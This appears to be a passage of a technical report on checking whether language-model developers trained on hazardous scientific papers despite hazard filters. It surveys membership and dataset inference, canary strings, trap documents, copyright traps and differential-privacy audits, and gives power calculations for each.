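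Suitable non-members are hard to find even when the text is very uniform. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) collected 1,400 posts by a single blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450 of them for one pass. They then ran the standard procedure on posts outside those 450, using other posts as the held-out set. Every test falsely indicated that the model had been trained on the posts, with p-values of 0.002 or lower, even though a classifier given only the text could barely tell the two sets apart (AUC 0.52 to 0.59).

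Zhao and colleagues explain that each post has its own subject and vocabulary, and that the gap widened when they took more excerpts from each post. A t-test that counts 25 excerpts from one post as 25 independent pieces of evidence will overstate the significance of the result. An auditor of scientific papers should therefore keep all passages from a paper in the same half, A or B, and count each paper once when calculating significance.

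### Writing the held-out set by machine

Zhao and colleagues propose generating the held-out set. They cut the suspect documents into snippets of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them, and fine-tune a language model, the generator, on some of them. They then prompt the generator with the opening of each remaining snippet, and it produces a new ending. The real endings become the suspect set and the generated endings become the held-out set. The two sets are closely comparable because each real ending has a generated counterpart that follows the same opening.

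Generated text still differs a little from human text, and the method corrects for this by comparing two classifiers. Both classify endings as real or generated, but one uses only the text, while the other also uses membership scores from the model under test. If that model was trained on the real endings, the scores should help the second classifier. A t-test checks whether the second classifier separates the pairs better than the first.

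Adding the scores raised the classifier's AUC from 0.546 to 0.581 (p < 0.001) for biomedical papers in the Pile that a Pythia model had been trained on, but only from 0.547 to 0.555 (p = 0.11) for papers from outside the training data. At a threshold of 0.05, the method correctly identified the member and non-member sets for all 16 sources the team tried. But four of the 16 non-member sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, and would have been false positives at the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used.

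The method fails in the developer's favour when the generated text is poor. In one check, the team replaced the generated endings with paraphrases by GPT-4. A text-only classifier could distinguish these from human writing almost perfectly, so adding the membership scores could not improve the result, and the p-value was 1.0 even for data the model had been trained on. In an audit, a careless reader would take that p-value as strong support for the developer's claim to have excluded the data.

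### Finding unseen papers on hazardous subjects

For hazardous papers, each source of held-out documents has its own defect. Papers published after the developer gathered its data are the easiest to collect, but they have the same date problem as WikiMIA. Maini and colleagues used Min-K% to compare older Wikipedia articles that Pythia had never been trained on with articles from after its training. They got an AUC of 0.7, as if the older articles had been members.

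An auditor could narrow the gap by comparing papers from the month before the cut-off date with papers from the month after it. Zhang and colleagues discuss a test of this kind on arXiv papers, in which simple classifiers couldn't tell the two months apart. But a cut-off date is only the date of the most recent material in a corpus. If the developer had copied arXiv a year before the cut-off, neither month's papers could have been in the training data. The test would find no difference, and the auditor might conclude that the hazard filter had removed papers the developer never collected.

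Laboratories and journals hold unpublished manuscripts that the developer almost certainly hasn't seen, but using them would bring back the problems with drafts and publication, and somebody would have to gather unpublished hazardous work in one place. The synthetic method has a similar drawback, because the auditor would have to train a generator to continue hazardous papers. Zhao and colleagues also note that generated text tends to be simpler than human text and so easier to predict. This hides training, because a paper the model was trained on no longer looks unusually predictable compared with the generated text.

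Puerto and colleagues suggest that data owners take their known non-members from material they discarded while cleaning their collections. An auditor testing a hazard filter can't assume that the documents the filter discarded are non-members, because the audit is meant to find out whether they are.

The developer could help by setting aside a random tenth of the hazardous papers it had collected before running the filter. The papers set aside and the rest would all be published and equally discussed and quoted elsewhere, which would largely remove the publication effect. But the auditor would have to trust that the developer kept the set-aside papers out of training. When an author accuses a developer, she has reason to keep her held-out set secret, because a leak into training would weaken her case. Here a leak would help the developer, because if it trained on both groups, they would look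 alike and the test would find no difference.

### Text replies only

*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs neither the model's loss nor a held-out set. It applies to datasets of questions and answers that developers use for fine-tuning. The tester takes five open models that never trained on the dataset and fine-tunes a copy of each on it. The tester then keeps only the questions for which every fine-tuned copy gives an answer much closer to the dataset's answer than its original does. For each of these questions, the tester checks whether the suspect model's answer is clearly closer to the answers of the fine-tuned copies than to those of the originals. If it is for most of the questions, the tester concludes that the developer used the dataset.

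On four public datasets, the method correctly classified all 80 models trained on the data and all 80 that were not. In a harder test, the models not trained on the tested data had been fine-tuned on the other half of the same dataset. The method wrongly classified two of 20 public models as trained on the tested data for one dataset and three of 20 for another.

The result depended heavily on the choice of questions. When Zhou and colleagues used every question in the dataset, the verdict was "not used" for all 160 models, including the 80 that had trained on it. Most questions had too little effect on the models' answers, and the rules count such questions as evidence against use.

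It would be hard to adapt this to hazardous papers in pretraining. Papers don't come as question-and-answer pairs, a single pass in pretraining has much less effect than three or four passes of fine-tuning, and a commercial model may refuse to answer at all. The tester would also have to fine-tune five models on the hazardous papers, creating the kind of model that the filter was meant to prevent.

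### When only part of the collection leaked

So far we have assumed that the developer trained on either all of the collection or none of it. But a developer that ran a hazard filter honestly may still have trained on 1% or 10% of a list of hazardous papers.

Zhou and colleagues retrained models on random parts of their datasets. With 75% of the samples, the method missed one model in ten on two of the four datasets. With 50%, it missed models on all four, including three in ten on two of them. They argue that detecting the use of a small subset is outside the scope of dataset inference. Puerto and colleagues tested mixed sets of 20 questions, and when half of the questions were members of the training data, the test was right only half the time. A hazard filter that let through half of the hazardous documents would have failed badly, and these tests could still miss it.

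The loss of power follows from the sample-size formula. If the developer trained on a share L of the papers, the average trace shrinks to L times its full size. Assuming that the noise stays the same, d shrinks by the same factor, and the number of pairs grows with the square:

pairs needed = (pairs needed if all leaked) / L²

The next table starts from the 13 pairs that sufficed in the OLMo 2 experiment. The rest is arithmetic that nobody has tested.

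| Share of papers that leaked | Pairs for 80% power | Pairs for 95% power |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 13 | 22 |
| 50% | 52 | 88 |
| 10% | 1,300 | 2,200 |
| 5% | 5,200 | 8,800 |
| 1% | 130,000 | 220,000 |

Each pair consists of one suspect paper and one matched paper known not to be in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist from 24,453 documents on weapons-relevant biology, so an auditor would probably run out of hazardous papers long before reaching the 130,000 pairs needed to detect a 1% leak. With the older checkpoint as the reference, Banaei and colleagues needed 87 pairs, which rises to 8,700 for a 10% leak.

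The same reasoning shows what an auditor with a fixed list could conclude. Suppose that the list has 200 papers, each with a matched non-member, and that the average difference between them is exactly zero. The highest leak rate still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is:

highest leak rate = 1.645 / (d × √pairs)

With d = 0.71, this gives about 16%, or 33 of the 200 papers. A thousand pairs would lower the limit to about 7%. This test applies the reversed null hypothesis to a collection. The auditor needs a trustworthy value of d, and it has to come from papers of the same kind that the model is known to have been trained on. If the true d is half the assumed value, the limit doubles.

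### Picking out the suspicious papers

A test that compares averages may be poor at detecting a small leak, because a few leaked papers could stand out while barely changing the average. The framework of Niu and colleagues looks for such outliers, both within a paper and across a collection.

They divide each document into chunks and combine several scores into one for each chunk, using weights fitted on documents known to be members or non-members. Each chunk then gets a p-value, roughly the share of non-member chunks that score at least as high. To combine the chunks, they transform each p-value into cot(πp) and take the mean. A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0, while 0.01 becomes about 32, so one chunk with a low p-value can raise the whole document's score even if the other eight are unremarkable. This would suit a case where the developer trained on only one section of a paper, perhaps because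 another page quoted that section.

On arXiv papers and a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, this gave an AUC of 0.755 for single papers, against 0.534 for loss alone. Most of the improvement in AUC came from combining several scores, since simply averaging the chunks did equally well (0.760). The transformation did help at a 1% false positive rate, where it raised power from 7.4% to 15.6%.

Niu and colleagues test a whole collection by comparing the full distribution of its document scores with that of known non-members, so the test can respond to a few unusually high scores as well as to a shift in the average. When half of the arXiv papers were members, it detected about 75% of collections of 30 papers and nearly all collections of 100. Small leaks were hard to find even in a model the team fine-tuned on synthetic educational texts for ten passes, which should leave a much stronger trace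 than one pass of pretraining. When 10% of a collection came from the training data, the test detected between 9.1% and 26.2% of collections, depending on their size, compared with the up to 5% it would flag by chance alone.

The framework can also list the individual documents that look suspicious. It sorts the m documents by p-value, smallest first, and finds the largest rank r for which:

p-value at rank r ≤ (r/m) × q

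Every paper up to that rank goes on the list, and q caps the expected share of non-members on it. With 100 papers and q = 10%, a single leaked paper needs a p-value of 0.001 or less to be listed on its own. The smallest p-value the method can give is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of known non-members used for comparison, so the auditor would need at least 999 known non-members. Few auditors could find 999 hazardous papers that a developer certainly didn't train on.

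In the arXiv experiment, the share of false accusations stayed within the 10% cap, but even when every paper in the collection was a member, the lists included only about 11% to 13% of them. A paper's absence from the list is therefore very weak evidence that it was excluded from the training data. For medical questions and answers that another model had been trained on twice during fine-tuning, the lists included about 75% of members when half the collection came from the training data. The result still depended on suitable non-members for comparison. When the team used too many with long answers, the share of false accusations exceeded the cap for collections with few members.

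An auditor can reduce the dilution by choosing papers that a filter is likely to miss. For the filter of O'Brien and colleagues, these would be hazardous papers with at most one term on its blocklist. For a commercial filter with a secret blocklist, the auditor would have to guess, and might try translations, badly scanned papers and papers with outdated terminology. Suppose that 1% of all hazardous papers leaked, but half of those in one such group did. By the arithmetic above, testing 52 pairs from that group would have the same 80% chance of revealing the leak as testing 130,000 pairs from the whole literature.

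## Planting canaries and trap documents in hazardous sources

Suitable comparison texts for hazardous papers are scarce, but an auditor can make them before the developer gathers its data. The auditor draws one text at random from a large set, publishes it, and keeps the rest unpublished as comparisons.

### The rank test

Zhang and colleagues, who reject ordinary membership tests as proof, accept this one under two conditions. The tester draws up a set of N possible canaries, picks one at random with equal chances, and publishes only that one. When the developer releases a model, the tester ranks all N by the model's loss, lowest first, and reports a detection if the published canary comes in the top k. If the developer did not train on the canary:

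false positive rate ≤ k/N

The proof takes two lines:

1. Whatever the model, at most k of the N candidates can occupy the top k places.
2. If the draw did not influence the model, the published canary is equally likely to be any of the N, so the chance that it is one of those k is at most k/N.

Suppose a news publisher adds a random nine-digit identifier, such as 456-844-200, to an article. There are a billion possible identifiers, so for a false positive rate of 1%, the real one has to be among the ten million with the lowest loss. Computing a billion losses is impractical, so the publisher could compare the real identifier with a random sample of 9,999 unused ones. If 37 of those have a lower loss, the real one ranks 38th out of 10,000. An identifier absent from training would rank at least that high only 0.38% of the time.

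Any model will find some identifiers easy to predict, such as 123-456-789, but the bound already includes the small chance of drawing one of them. The test also avoids the problem of the "bad" model, which happens to behave oddly on one particular text. The probability is over draws of the canary and not only over training runs, so nobody has to retrain the model. The auditor also doesn't have to find the 999 known non-members that the method of Niu and colleagues required, because a computer can instantly generate 999 unused strings for comparison.

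The canary must be drawn at random, and publishing it must not change anything else the developer might collect. Harry Potter fails the second condition because so many people wrote about him. Zhang and colleagues suggest putting a meaningless string in a part of the page's HTML that browsers don't display, where a crawler may pick it up but hardly anyone will read or discuss it.

The bound applies only to false alarms. How often the test misses a canary depends on how strongly models respond to canaries, which several teams have measured experimentally.

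### How many copies a canary needs

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to catch anyone who copied their maps. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried the same idea on CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that a partner team trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens of English, French and code. They had another model write nonsense passages of 25, 50 or 100 tokens, and inserted each into one public-domain book between 1 and 1,000 times. For comparison, they generated other passages in the same way and left them out of the training data. The table gives the AUC of the reference ratio for distinguishing 500 inserted passages from 500 that were left out.

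| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

With samples of this size, guessing would score between about 0.46 and 0.54. Only the longest traps with the most copies did really well, and the model was trained on each copy twice, so 1,000 copies meant about 2,000 exposures. A nine-digit identifier makes the arithmetic of false alarms easy to follow, but it is shorter than any of these traps and would probably be a poor canary.

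Even an AUC of 0.748 gives a single trap only about 8% power at a 1% false positive rate, if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. Pooling traps helps more than pooling did in dataset inference, because the auditor can generate unlimited alternatives and so measure almost exactly how unused traps score. On the same assumption, 13 different traps, each still copied 1,000 times, would give 95% power at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 25 traps if each had only one alternative.

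Traps are easier to detect when their text is less predictable. Among the longest and most repeated traps, Meeus and colleagues found an AUC of roughly 0.65 for the most predictable text and 0.8 for the least predictable. Repeating a 50-token passage from the book itself 100 times left no detectable trace (AUC 0.492, where 0.5 is chance).

*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) proposes that an owner add the same string of random characters, which is about as unpredictable as text can be, to every document in a collection before publishing it. The owner later compares the model's loss on this string, called a data watermark, with its loss on unused random strings of the same length, much as in the rank test. In small models trained on 100 million tokens, adding the watermark to more documents lowered its loss, with little further gain beyond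 200 documents. Longer watermarks also worked better, because losses on the unused strings varied less, which made a low loss stand out.

Wei and colleagues also found natural watermarks in BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. These were cryptographic hashes, random-looking strings of letters and digits, in StackExchange posts. BLOOM's makers published most of its training data, so anyone can count how often each hash occurs. The team considered a hash detected if its loss was at least two standard deviations below the average for random strings, which gives a false positive rate below 5%. Detection became reliable at about 90 occurrences. Some of the longest hashes, at 128 characters, were more than ten standard deviations below the average after as few as 12 occurrences. Two other hashes occurred many times but had weak scores because all the copies were in one document. An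 auditor should therefore spread copies of a canary over many pages.

The difference between 90 copies here and 1,000 in CroissantLLM probably has several causes. BLOOM has over a hundred times as many parameters and trained on about a ninth as much text, and hashes are harder to predict than nonsense prose. Neither number applies directly to a current commercial model. When Wei and colleagues enlarged the training data in their own experiments, watermarks became weaker in a model of 70 million parameters but hardly changed in one of 410 million. If only a watermark's share of the data mattered, 90 copies in BLOOM's 341 billion tokens would correspond to about 2,600 in the 10 trillion that OpenAI gives as a minimum for GPT-6 Astra, but a larger model might need fewer.

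### Canaries that survive deduplication

Many developers deduplicate their training data by removing whole documents that closely resemble one another, and some also remove any passage of 50 or more tokens that appears word for word elsewhere. To get past this passage-level deduplication, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, inserted ten copies of each 100-token trap into a book and replaced a few tokens in every copy but the first.

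With ten exact copies, the AUC was 0.90. Replacing four tokens in each copy lowered it only to 0.87, and replacing 32 lowered it to 0.68, still above the 0.59 for a single copy. When the four replacements were at random positions, the longest run that two copies shared averaged 61 tokens, long enough for a 50-token rule to catch. Spacing the replacements evenly reduced this average to 41 tokens and barely changed the AUC (0.861).

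These AUCs are much higher than the ones for CroissantLLM's pretraining because Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on just 100 books containing the traps. They found that how strongly the model memorized the traps depended heavily on the learning rate. The experiment shows how much harder a trap is to detect when its copies vary, but not that ten copies would be enough in pretraining.

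Other teams have tried to make the mark less conspicuous. Wei and colleagues tested replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, a change readers can't see. *LexiMark* (2025) describes swapping unpredictable words for even less predictable synonyms. But lookalike letters would be a bad choice for testing a hazard filter. If the filter searches for a pathogen's name and one letter of the name is Cyrillic, the search fails, and the document gets through for a reason that doesn't apply to real hazardous papers.

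*SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for such canaries but has the least evidence behind it. It describes five kinds: a rare word, a novel phrase, an unusual word order, a distinctive factual claim, and an identifier in code comments. Weinberg reports an overall AUC of 0.892 from 36,000 trials, but all of them were simulated, and he trained no language model. The simulator draws random numbers from a bell curve to stand for log-probabilities, and shifts the curve upwards when the imaginary model has trained on the canaries. Weinberg chose the size of the shift to fit earlier studies of memorisation.

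The results therefore largely reflect the simulator's assumptions. Unusual word order, which the simulator had given the smallest shift, came last with an AUC of 0.875. Two of the four terms in the formula for the shift don't depend on the number of canaries, so even a handful would appear to leave a trace. The claim that the method still works after complete paraphrasing (AUC 0.864) comes from the same simulator. Even in the most favourable case that Weinberg highlights, with a power of 73.4% at a 1% false positive rate, failing to detect a canary would only lower the suspected probability that the developer trained on the text from 10% to 2.9%. His procedure sensibly records a result below the threshold as "inconclusive" rather than as proof that the developer left the text out.

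### The BIG-bench string

BIG-bench, a large collection of language model tests published in 2022, has a canary in its files, a unique hexadecimal string. The string is meant to let developers find and drop every document that contains it, so that models don't train on the answers.

This did not keep the tests out of GPT-4. According to *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023), OpenAI said it had inadvertently mixed parts of BIG-bench into the training set and therefore did not evaluate the model on the benchmark. People later got several models to recite the string. The post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, among models from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

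A correct recitation is strong evidence that the string was in the training data, provided the model could not look it up on the web. Zhang and colleagues estimate the chance of a lucky match as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs, which is negligible for a long random string. But a recitation doesn't show which page the string came from. Other benchmark creators copied the BIG-bench canary into their own longer strings, hoping that developers who already filtered for BIG-bench would drop their files too, and bloggers pasted it into posts about evaluations, so a model could learn it without training on any test questions.

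*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* nevertheless takes the recitation as a sign that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. A less damaging explanation is that the model learned the canary string from pages, such as blog posts, that contain it but no test questions. Google's Dave Orr confirmed, according to *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, that the company searches for the contents of the tests and not for the string, so such pages would stay in the training data even if the filter worked as intended. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* describes this approach as weaker than filtering on the string. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that it is stronger, because it also catches test questions copied without the string.

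jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays a finding that GPT-4's base model, before any training as an assistant, could recall large portions of the code for four of the 19 BIG-bench tasks tested. This is better evidence than the canary string because it suggests that the training data included the files themselves or close copies.

The same ambiguity would affect a canary in hazardous text. Once the string is public and people copy it into other documents, detecting it no longer shows that a hazardous document entered the training data.

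### Designing a trap for a hazard filter

The testers in the experiments described above wanted to know whether a developer had used a text. None of them put a canary through a hazard filter, so the following design is a proposal based on their results.

A trap document is harmless but carries a canary, and a hazard filter should still remove it. An auditor publishes many of them before the developer collects its data. If the canary later turns up in the model, either at least some of the traps got past the filter or the developer never ran a filter.

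The hardest part of making a trap document is choosing its text. A history of arms control treaties would be harmless, but a developer could reasonably point out that a good filter should keep it. A working laboratory protocol would test the filter fairly, but publishing it would be unacceptable. A middle option is a protocol for an organism that doesn't exist, with reagents and quantities that do nothing. It would have the vocabulary and layout of dangerous material but would not contain the dangerous information. Biosecurity specialists would have to check that nothing in it applies to a real organism.

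The auditor also needs some basis for saying that the filter should catch a trap document. One option is to run drafts through the public filter of O'Brien and colleagues and keep the ones it removes. A commercial filter may define hazardous content differently, so it would help to get the developer's definition in writing before publishing anything.

Testers should place traps where real hazardous papers appear, such as on the same preprint servers, journal sites and forums. A developer that collected the real papers would then probably have collected the traps too. A trap on an obscure new website mainly tests whether a crawler found the site.

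The number of copies depends on the leak rate the auditor hopes to detect:

traps to publish = copies needed in training / (share collected × leak rate)

If 90 copies of a canary are enough, as in BLOOM, and the developer collects every trap, the auditor needs 900 traps to detect a leak rate of 10% and 9,000 to detect 1%. For dataset inference, the corresponding numbers were 1,300 and 130,000 pairs. As the leak rate L falls, the number of traps grows with 1/L instead of 1/L², because each leaked copy strengthens the model's memory of the same string.

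This works only if the trap documents share a canary but otherwise differ. A filter would give 9,000 copies of one page nearly the same score, so it would keep or remove them all together. Even if the filter kept them, deduplication would probably leave only one. If the canary itself is long enough for deduplication to catch, the auditor could make evenly spaced changes to its copies, as Shilov and colleagues did.

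The developer must not know which documents are traps, or it could remove only those and leave real hazardous documents in the training data. Testing can reveal the traps because the queries pass through the developer's servers. The rank test offers some protection because the auditor submits the canary along with thousands of unused alternatives, and nothing in the queries marks the real one. The developer could still find it by searching its raw data for all of them. It is therefore safest to use each canary once and plant new ones for testing later models.

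Finally, the auditor should leave a record with a trusted party in advance. Weinberg's plan includes a sealed record of the canaries, their type and the share of documents carrying them. For a rank test, the record should also contain the full set of candidates, how the canaries were drawn from it, the address of every trap, the score and the threshold. Otherwise, nobody could rule out that the auditor looked at the model first and then picked a string that happened to rank well. The record has to cover every canary, including those the test doesn't detect, because someone who plants 100 different canaries and tests each at a 1% false positive rate has about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

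### How traps fail

A test may fail to detect a canary because the hazard filter removed the trap documents or because the developer never collected them. Suppose that the test detects a leaky filter 95% of the time if the developer collected the traps, that its false positive rate is 1%, and that the auditor initially puts the chance of a leaky filter at 10%. A negative result lowers that chance to 0.6% if the auditor is certain that the developer collected the traps, but only to 1.6% if the chance of collection is 90%, and to 5.5% if it is 50%. Beyond a certain point, the auditor gains more from confirming that the developer collected the traps than from making the canary stronger.

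An auditor can check whether crawlers retrieved the trap pages by searching Common Crawl's public archive for them and looking through the web server's logs for visits by other crawlers. Meeus and colleagues put a trap into an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that Apache Nutch, the crawler software that Common Crawl uses, retrieved it. But developers usually strip retrieved pages down to their main text, which may remove a hidden string. The document could then enter the training data without its canary, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the filter had kept it out.

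Meeus and colleagues report that quality filters based on simple rules or on perplexity (how surprising a text is to a model) did not affect their traps. Shilov and colleagues expect the same of their traps because the text resembles human writing, but they leave the wide range of other filters to future work. Some developers remove text with a high proportion of special characters, a filter that random strings are more likely to fail. The auditor therefore faces a trade-off, because the strings that leave the clearest trace also look most like low-quality text. Auditors can put a second canary in harmless pages as a positive control, to check whether such strings survive the developer's ordinary processing.

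Traps can also raise false alarms, as the BIG-bench string illustrates. If a website copies the hidden string along with a harmless page, or a reader posts it to a forum, the developer may train on that copy even after removing every trap. The rank test would correctly show that the string was in the training data, but the auditor would wrongly conclude that the filter had failed. Searching for stray copies with an ordinary search engine risks revealing the string.

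Traps may differ from real hazardous documents, and no amount of repetition can fix that. Invented protocols are synthetic, like the documents on which the classifiers of Chen and colleagues scored so well. A filter might catch all of them and still miss a badly scanned paper from the 1970s, or a thesis that describes a dangerous method in unusual terms. Finding no trace of the traps in the model would therefore show at most that the filter removes documents like them.

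Publishers could reduce this problem by adding the canary to pages that already hold hazardous papers. This would add no new dangerous material to the web, and it would test the filter on real hazardous documents. A large journal archive might also have enough relevant pages to detect a low leak rate without thousands of invented documents. But other sites may host copies of the same papers without the canary, and the test would not detect whether those copies got into the training data.

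A canary may be hard to detect even if it gets into the training data. Wei and colleagues' method requires log-probabilities, and they did not test whether watermarks survive post-training. The OLMo 2 experiment is encouraging on that point, but it involved ordinary documents.

### The ethics of seeding the web

A test that relies on thousands of fake protocols would leave them online for people to find. A student might take one seriously, or a biosecurity team might spend a week investigating it. Traps that are more convincing to a filter are also more likely to mislead people. Clear labels would help readers but also help the developer recognise the traps. Hidden canaries on existing pages avoid most of this problem, but they require the site owner's agreement. Posting traps on someone else's forum or preprint server without permission would be hard to distinguish from spam.

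Random strings have an advantage over some other canaries because they make no factual claims. Weinberg's list includes a plausible but distinctive factual claim, planted so that the model will associate it with a subject. In a software manual this might be a nuisance, but in biology it would mean deliberately teaching models something untrue. Shilov and colleagues warn that malicious actors could likewise use varied copies to plant targeted misinformation in models.

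Publishing the methods could also make it easier for developers acting in bad faith to evade such traps, as Meeus and colleagues acknowledge about their own research. The sealed record needs particular care because its trap addresses also show where hazardous papers can be found. Whoever holds it should be able to protect it, and should release only the parts that another party needs to verify the result.

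## Randomised canary audits borrowed from differential privacy

Finding no trace of trap documents in a model means little unless the auditor knows how often the test detects traps that did get into training. Privacy researchers measure this by inserting such traps, called canaries, into the training data at random, training the model, and counting how many they can detect. Their purpose is to learn how much a model reveals about its training data rather than whether a filter worked, but an auditor can reuse the random insertion.

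### A limit on every membership test

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one document barely changes what a training procedure is likely to produce. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, give the standard definition. Because training involves chance, a procedure M applied to a dataset produces a random model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one document, and any set S of possible models:

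P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. δ is a tiny allowance for rare failures, and the calculations below set it to zero. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps how far any one document in a batch can move the parameters, then adds enough random noise to blur each document's contribution. A proof gives the resulting ε.

The guarantee limits every membership test, however clever. Let D contain the document and let D′ be the same data without it. Let S be all the models for which the test returns "member". The probability on the left is then the test's power, and the one on the right is its false positive rate:

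power ≤ e^ε × false positive rate

With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, no test can have more than 2.7% power. With ε = 4 the limit is 55%, and with ε = 8 the calculated limit is above 100%, so it has no effect.

Swapping D and D′, and letting S be the models for which the test returns "non-member", gives a limit on negative results:

(1 − power) / (1 − false positive rate) ≥ e^(−ε)

The left side is the likelihood ratio for a negative result. With ε = 1 it can't fall below 0.37 at any threshold, so a negative result lowers a 10% suspicion to 3.9% at best. If the test's false positive rate is 1%, the suspicion falls only to 9.8%. If a developer trained with strong differential privacy, an exclusion claim about a single document would be nearly impossible to check from the model.

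Few large models have such a guarantee. In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the loss of performance and the cost of rebuilding existing data pipelines. The guarantee weakens when a text appears several times, because the guarantee for k copies together is kε rather than ε. With ε = 1 and four copies, the limit on a test's power at a 1% false positive rate rises from 2.7% to 55%.

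### Canary exposure

Developers who test their own models for memorisation often report a canary's exposure, a measure that Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2019. It expresses the rank test on a logarithmic scale. For a canary ranked against n unused ones:

exposure = log₂(n) − log₂(rank)

The nine-digit identifier in the earlier example ranked 38th against 9,999 unused ones, which gives an exposure of 8.0. Each extra point of exposure halves the share of unused canaries that rank at least as high.

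Jagielski (2023) shows in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* that if the model memorised nothing, the median exposure is 1, because a typical canary lands in the middle of the ranking. A quarter of canaries have an exposure of 2 or more. The mean is about 1.44, because the logarithm gives extra weight to a few lucky high ranks, so an average exposure of 1.4 is no evidence of memorisation.

Jagielski also converts exposure into a statement about ε. Suppose the median exposure of the inserted canaries is 5. Half of them have a loss below the median, but only 1 in 32 unused canaries does. A test with its threshold at that loss has 50% power and a false positive rate of 3.1%. Rearranging the limit on power gives:

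ε ≥ ln(power / false positive rate) = ln 2 × (median exposure − 1)

Here ε is at least 2.8. A proper calculation has to allow for sampling error, and a tester who inserted each canary ten times has to divide the figure by ten.

### Guessing which canaries went in

Estimating power and the false positive rate for one particular document normally takes hundreds of training runs. Steinke and colleagues replace these with many canaries in a single run:

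1. Choose m canaries and flip a fair coin for each one to decide whether to include it in the training data.
2. Train the model once.
3. Score all m canaries, for example by how much the loss on each one fell during training.
4. Guess "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and make no guess about the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses.

Before anyone looks at the model, the odds that a given canary went in are even. Under differential privacy with δ = 0, seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, so:

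P(a guess is correct) ≤ e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

With ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, the limit is 75%. Steinke and colleagues prove that a high total of correct guesses is no more likely than it would be if each guess were independently correct with probability equal to this limit. This is their main contribution, because all the canaries share one model and earlier audits had assumed that the guesses were independent.

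Suppose 75 of 100 guesses are correct. The best single estimate is ε = ln 3, but a training run with a smaller ε might have produced 75 by luck. To allow for this, the auditor finds the success rate at which 75 or more correct guesses would occur 5% of the time. That rate is about 66.9%, and solving e^ε/(e^ε + 1) = 0.669 gives ε = 0.70. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that ε is at least 0.70. If a developer had claimed ε = 0.5, this result would show that the proof or the software contained an error.

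Steinke and colleagues tried the audit on image classifiers trained with DP-SGD, using 5,000 canaries. For models proven to have ε of at most 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit showed that ε was at least 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5, respectively. They had unusually good access, since they could see every intermediate state of the model and design canaries by their effect on the parameters. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that the method can underestimate ε even for a procedure that only adds bell-curve noise to a number, however carefully the auditor tunes it.

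The coin flips guard against the date problem that spoiled WikiMIA. Cebere and colleagues propose an audit that can be run on a finished model and needs no coin flips. It estimates how well a document's features alone predict membership and corrects for this, but gives only a lower bound on ε.

### What makes a canary detectable

In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that developers underestimate memorisation because they test for the wrong canaries. The usual canary is a string of random tokens. Panda and colleagues instead added a single "secret" token to the end of ordinary text and compared ways of choosing that token. They fine-tuned ten small models, showing each canary about once, and measured how often they could detect the canaries at a 1% false positive rate.

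For Qwen2.5-0.5B, random secrets gave 4.2% power. Choosing the rarest tokens in the data raised this to 15.0%, and choosing tokens that rarely follow the preceding one raised it to 19.2%. The best secrets, at 49.6%, were new tokens added to the model's vocabulary and used nowhere else. The model had no earlier training on these tokens, so even one exposure made a visible difference. The ranking differed on Llama-3.2-1B, where random secrets reached 44.2% and new tokens only 28.2%.

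These figures come from fine-tuning that trains the model only on the secret. In pretraining, a model learns to predict every token, so the score must also cover the ordinary text, which adds noise. When Panda and colleagues trained on every token, power on Qwen2.5-0.5B fell to 13.2% for new tokens and to 0.8% for random ones, which is no better than chance. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 for Llama-3.2-1B nearly doubled the power for new tokens, from 28.2% to 54.6%, though the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

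An outside auditor can't add tokens to a developer's vocabulary, but can publish text with rare word combinations. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) describes another kind of canary that needs only ordinary tokens. The Google team prompted a language model to write office emails at a high temperature, which makes it choose unlikely words more often. The emails read normally at a temperature of 0.8, but at 2.0 they start sensibly and then turn into nonsense.

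Mitchell and colleagues generated 6,000 canary emails at each temperature, inserted a random half into real emails from the energy company Enron, and fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 on the result. With ten copies of each canary, the test separated inserted from withheld canaries perfectly at the highest temperatures. Canaries made of completely random tokens worked less well unless the team inserted 30 copies of each. The team trained only a small set of added parameters, and the best temperature depended on how many there were. With very few, the model learned near-normal emails most easily, and with more it could also learn stranger ones.

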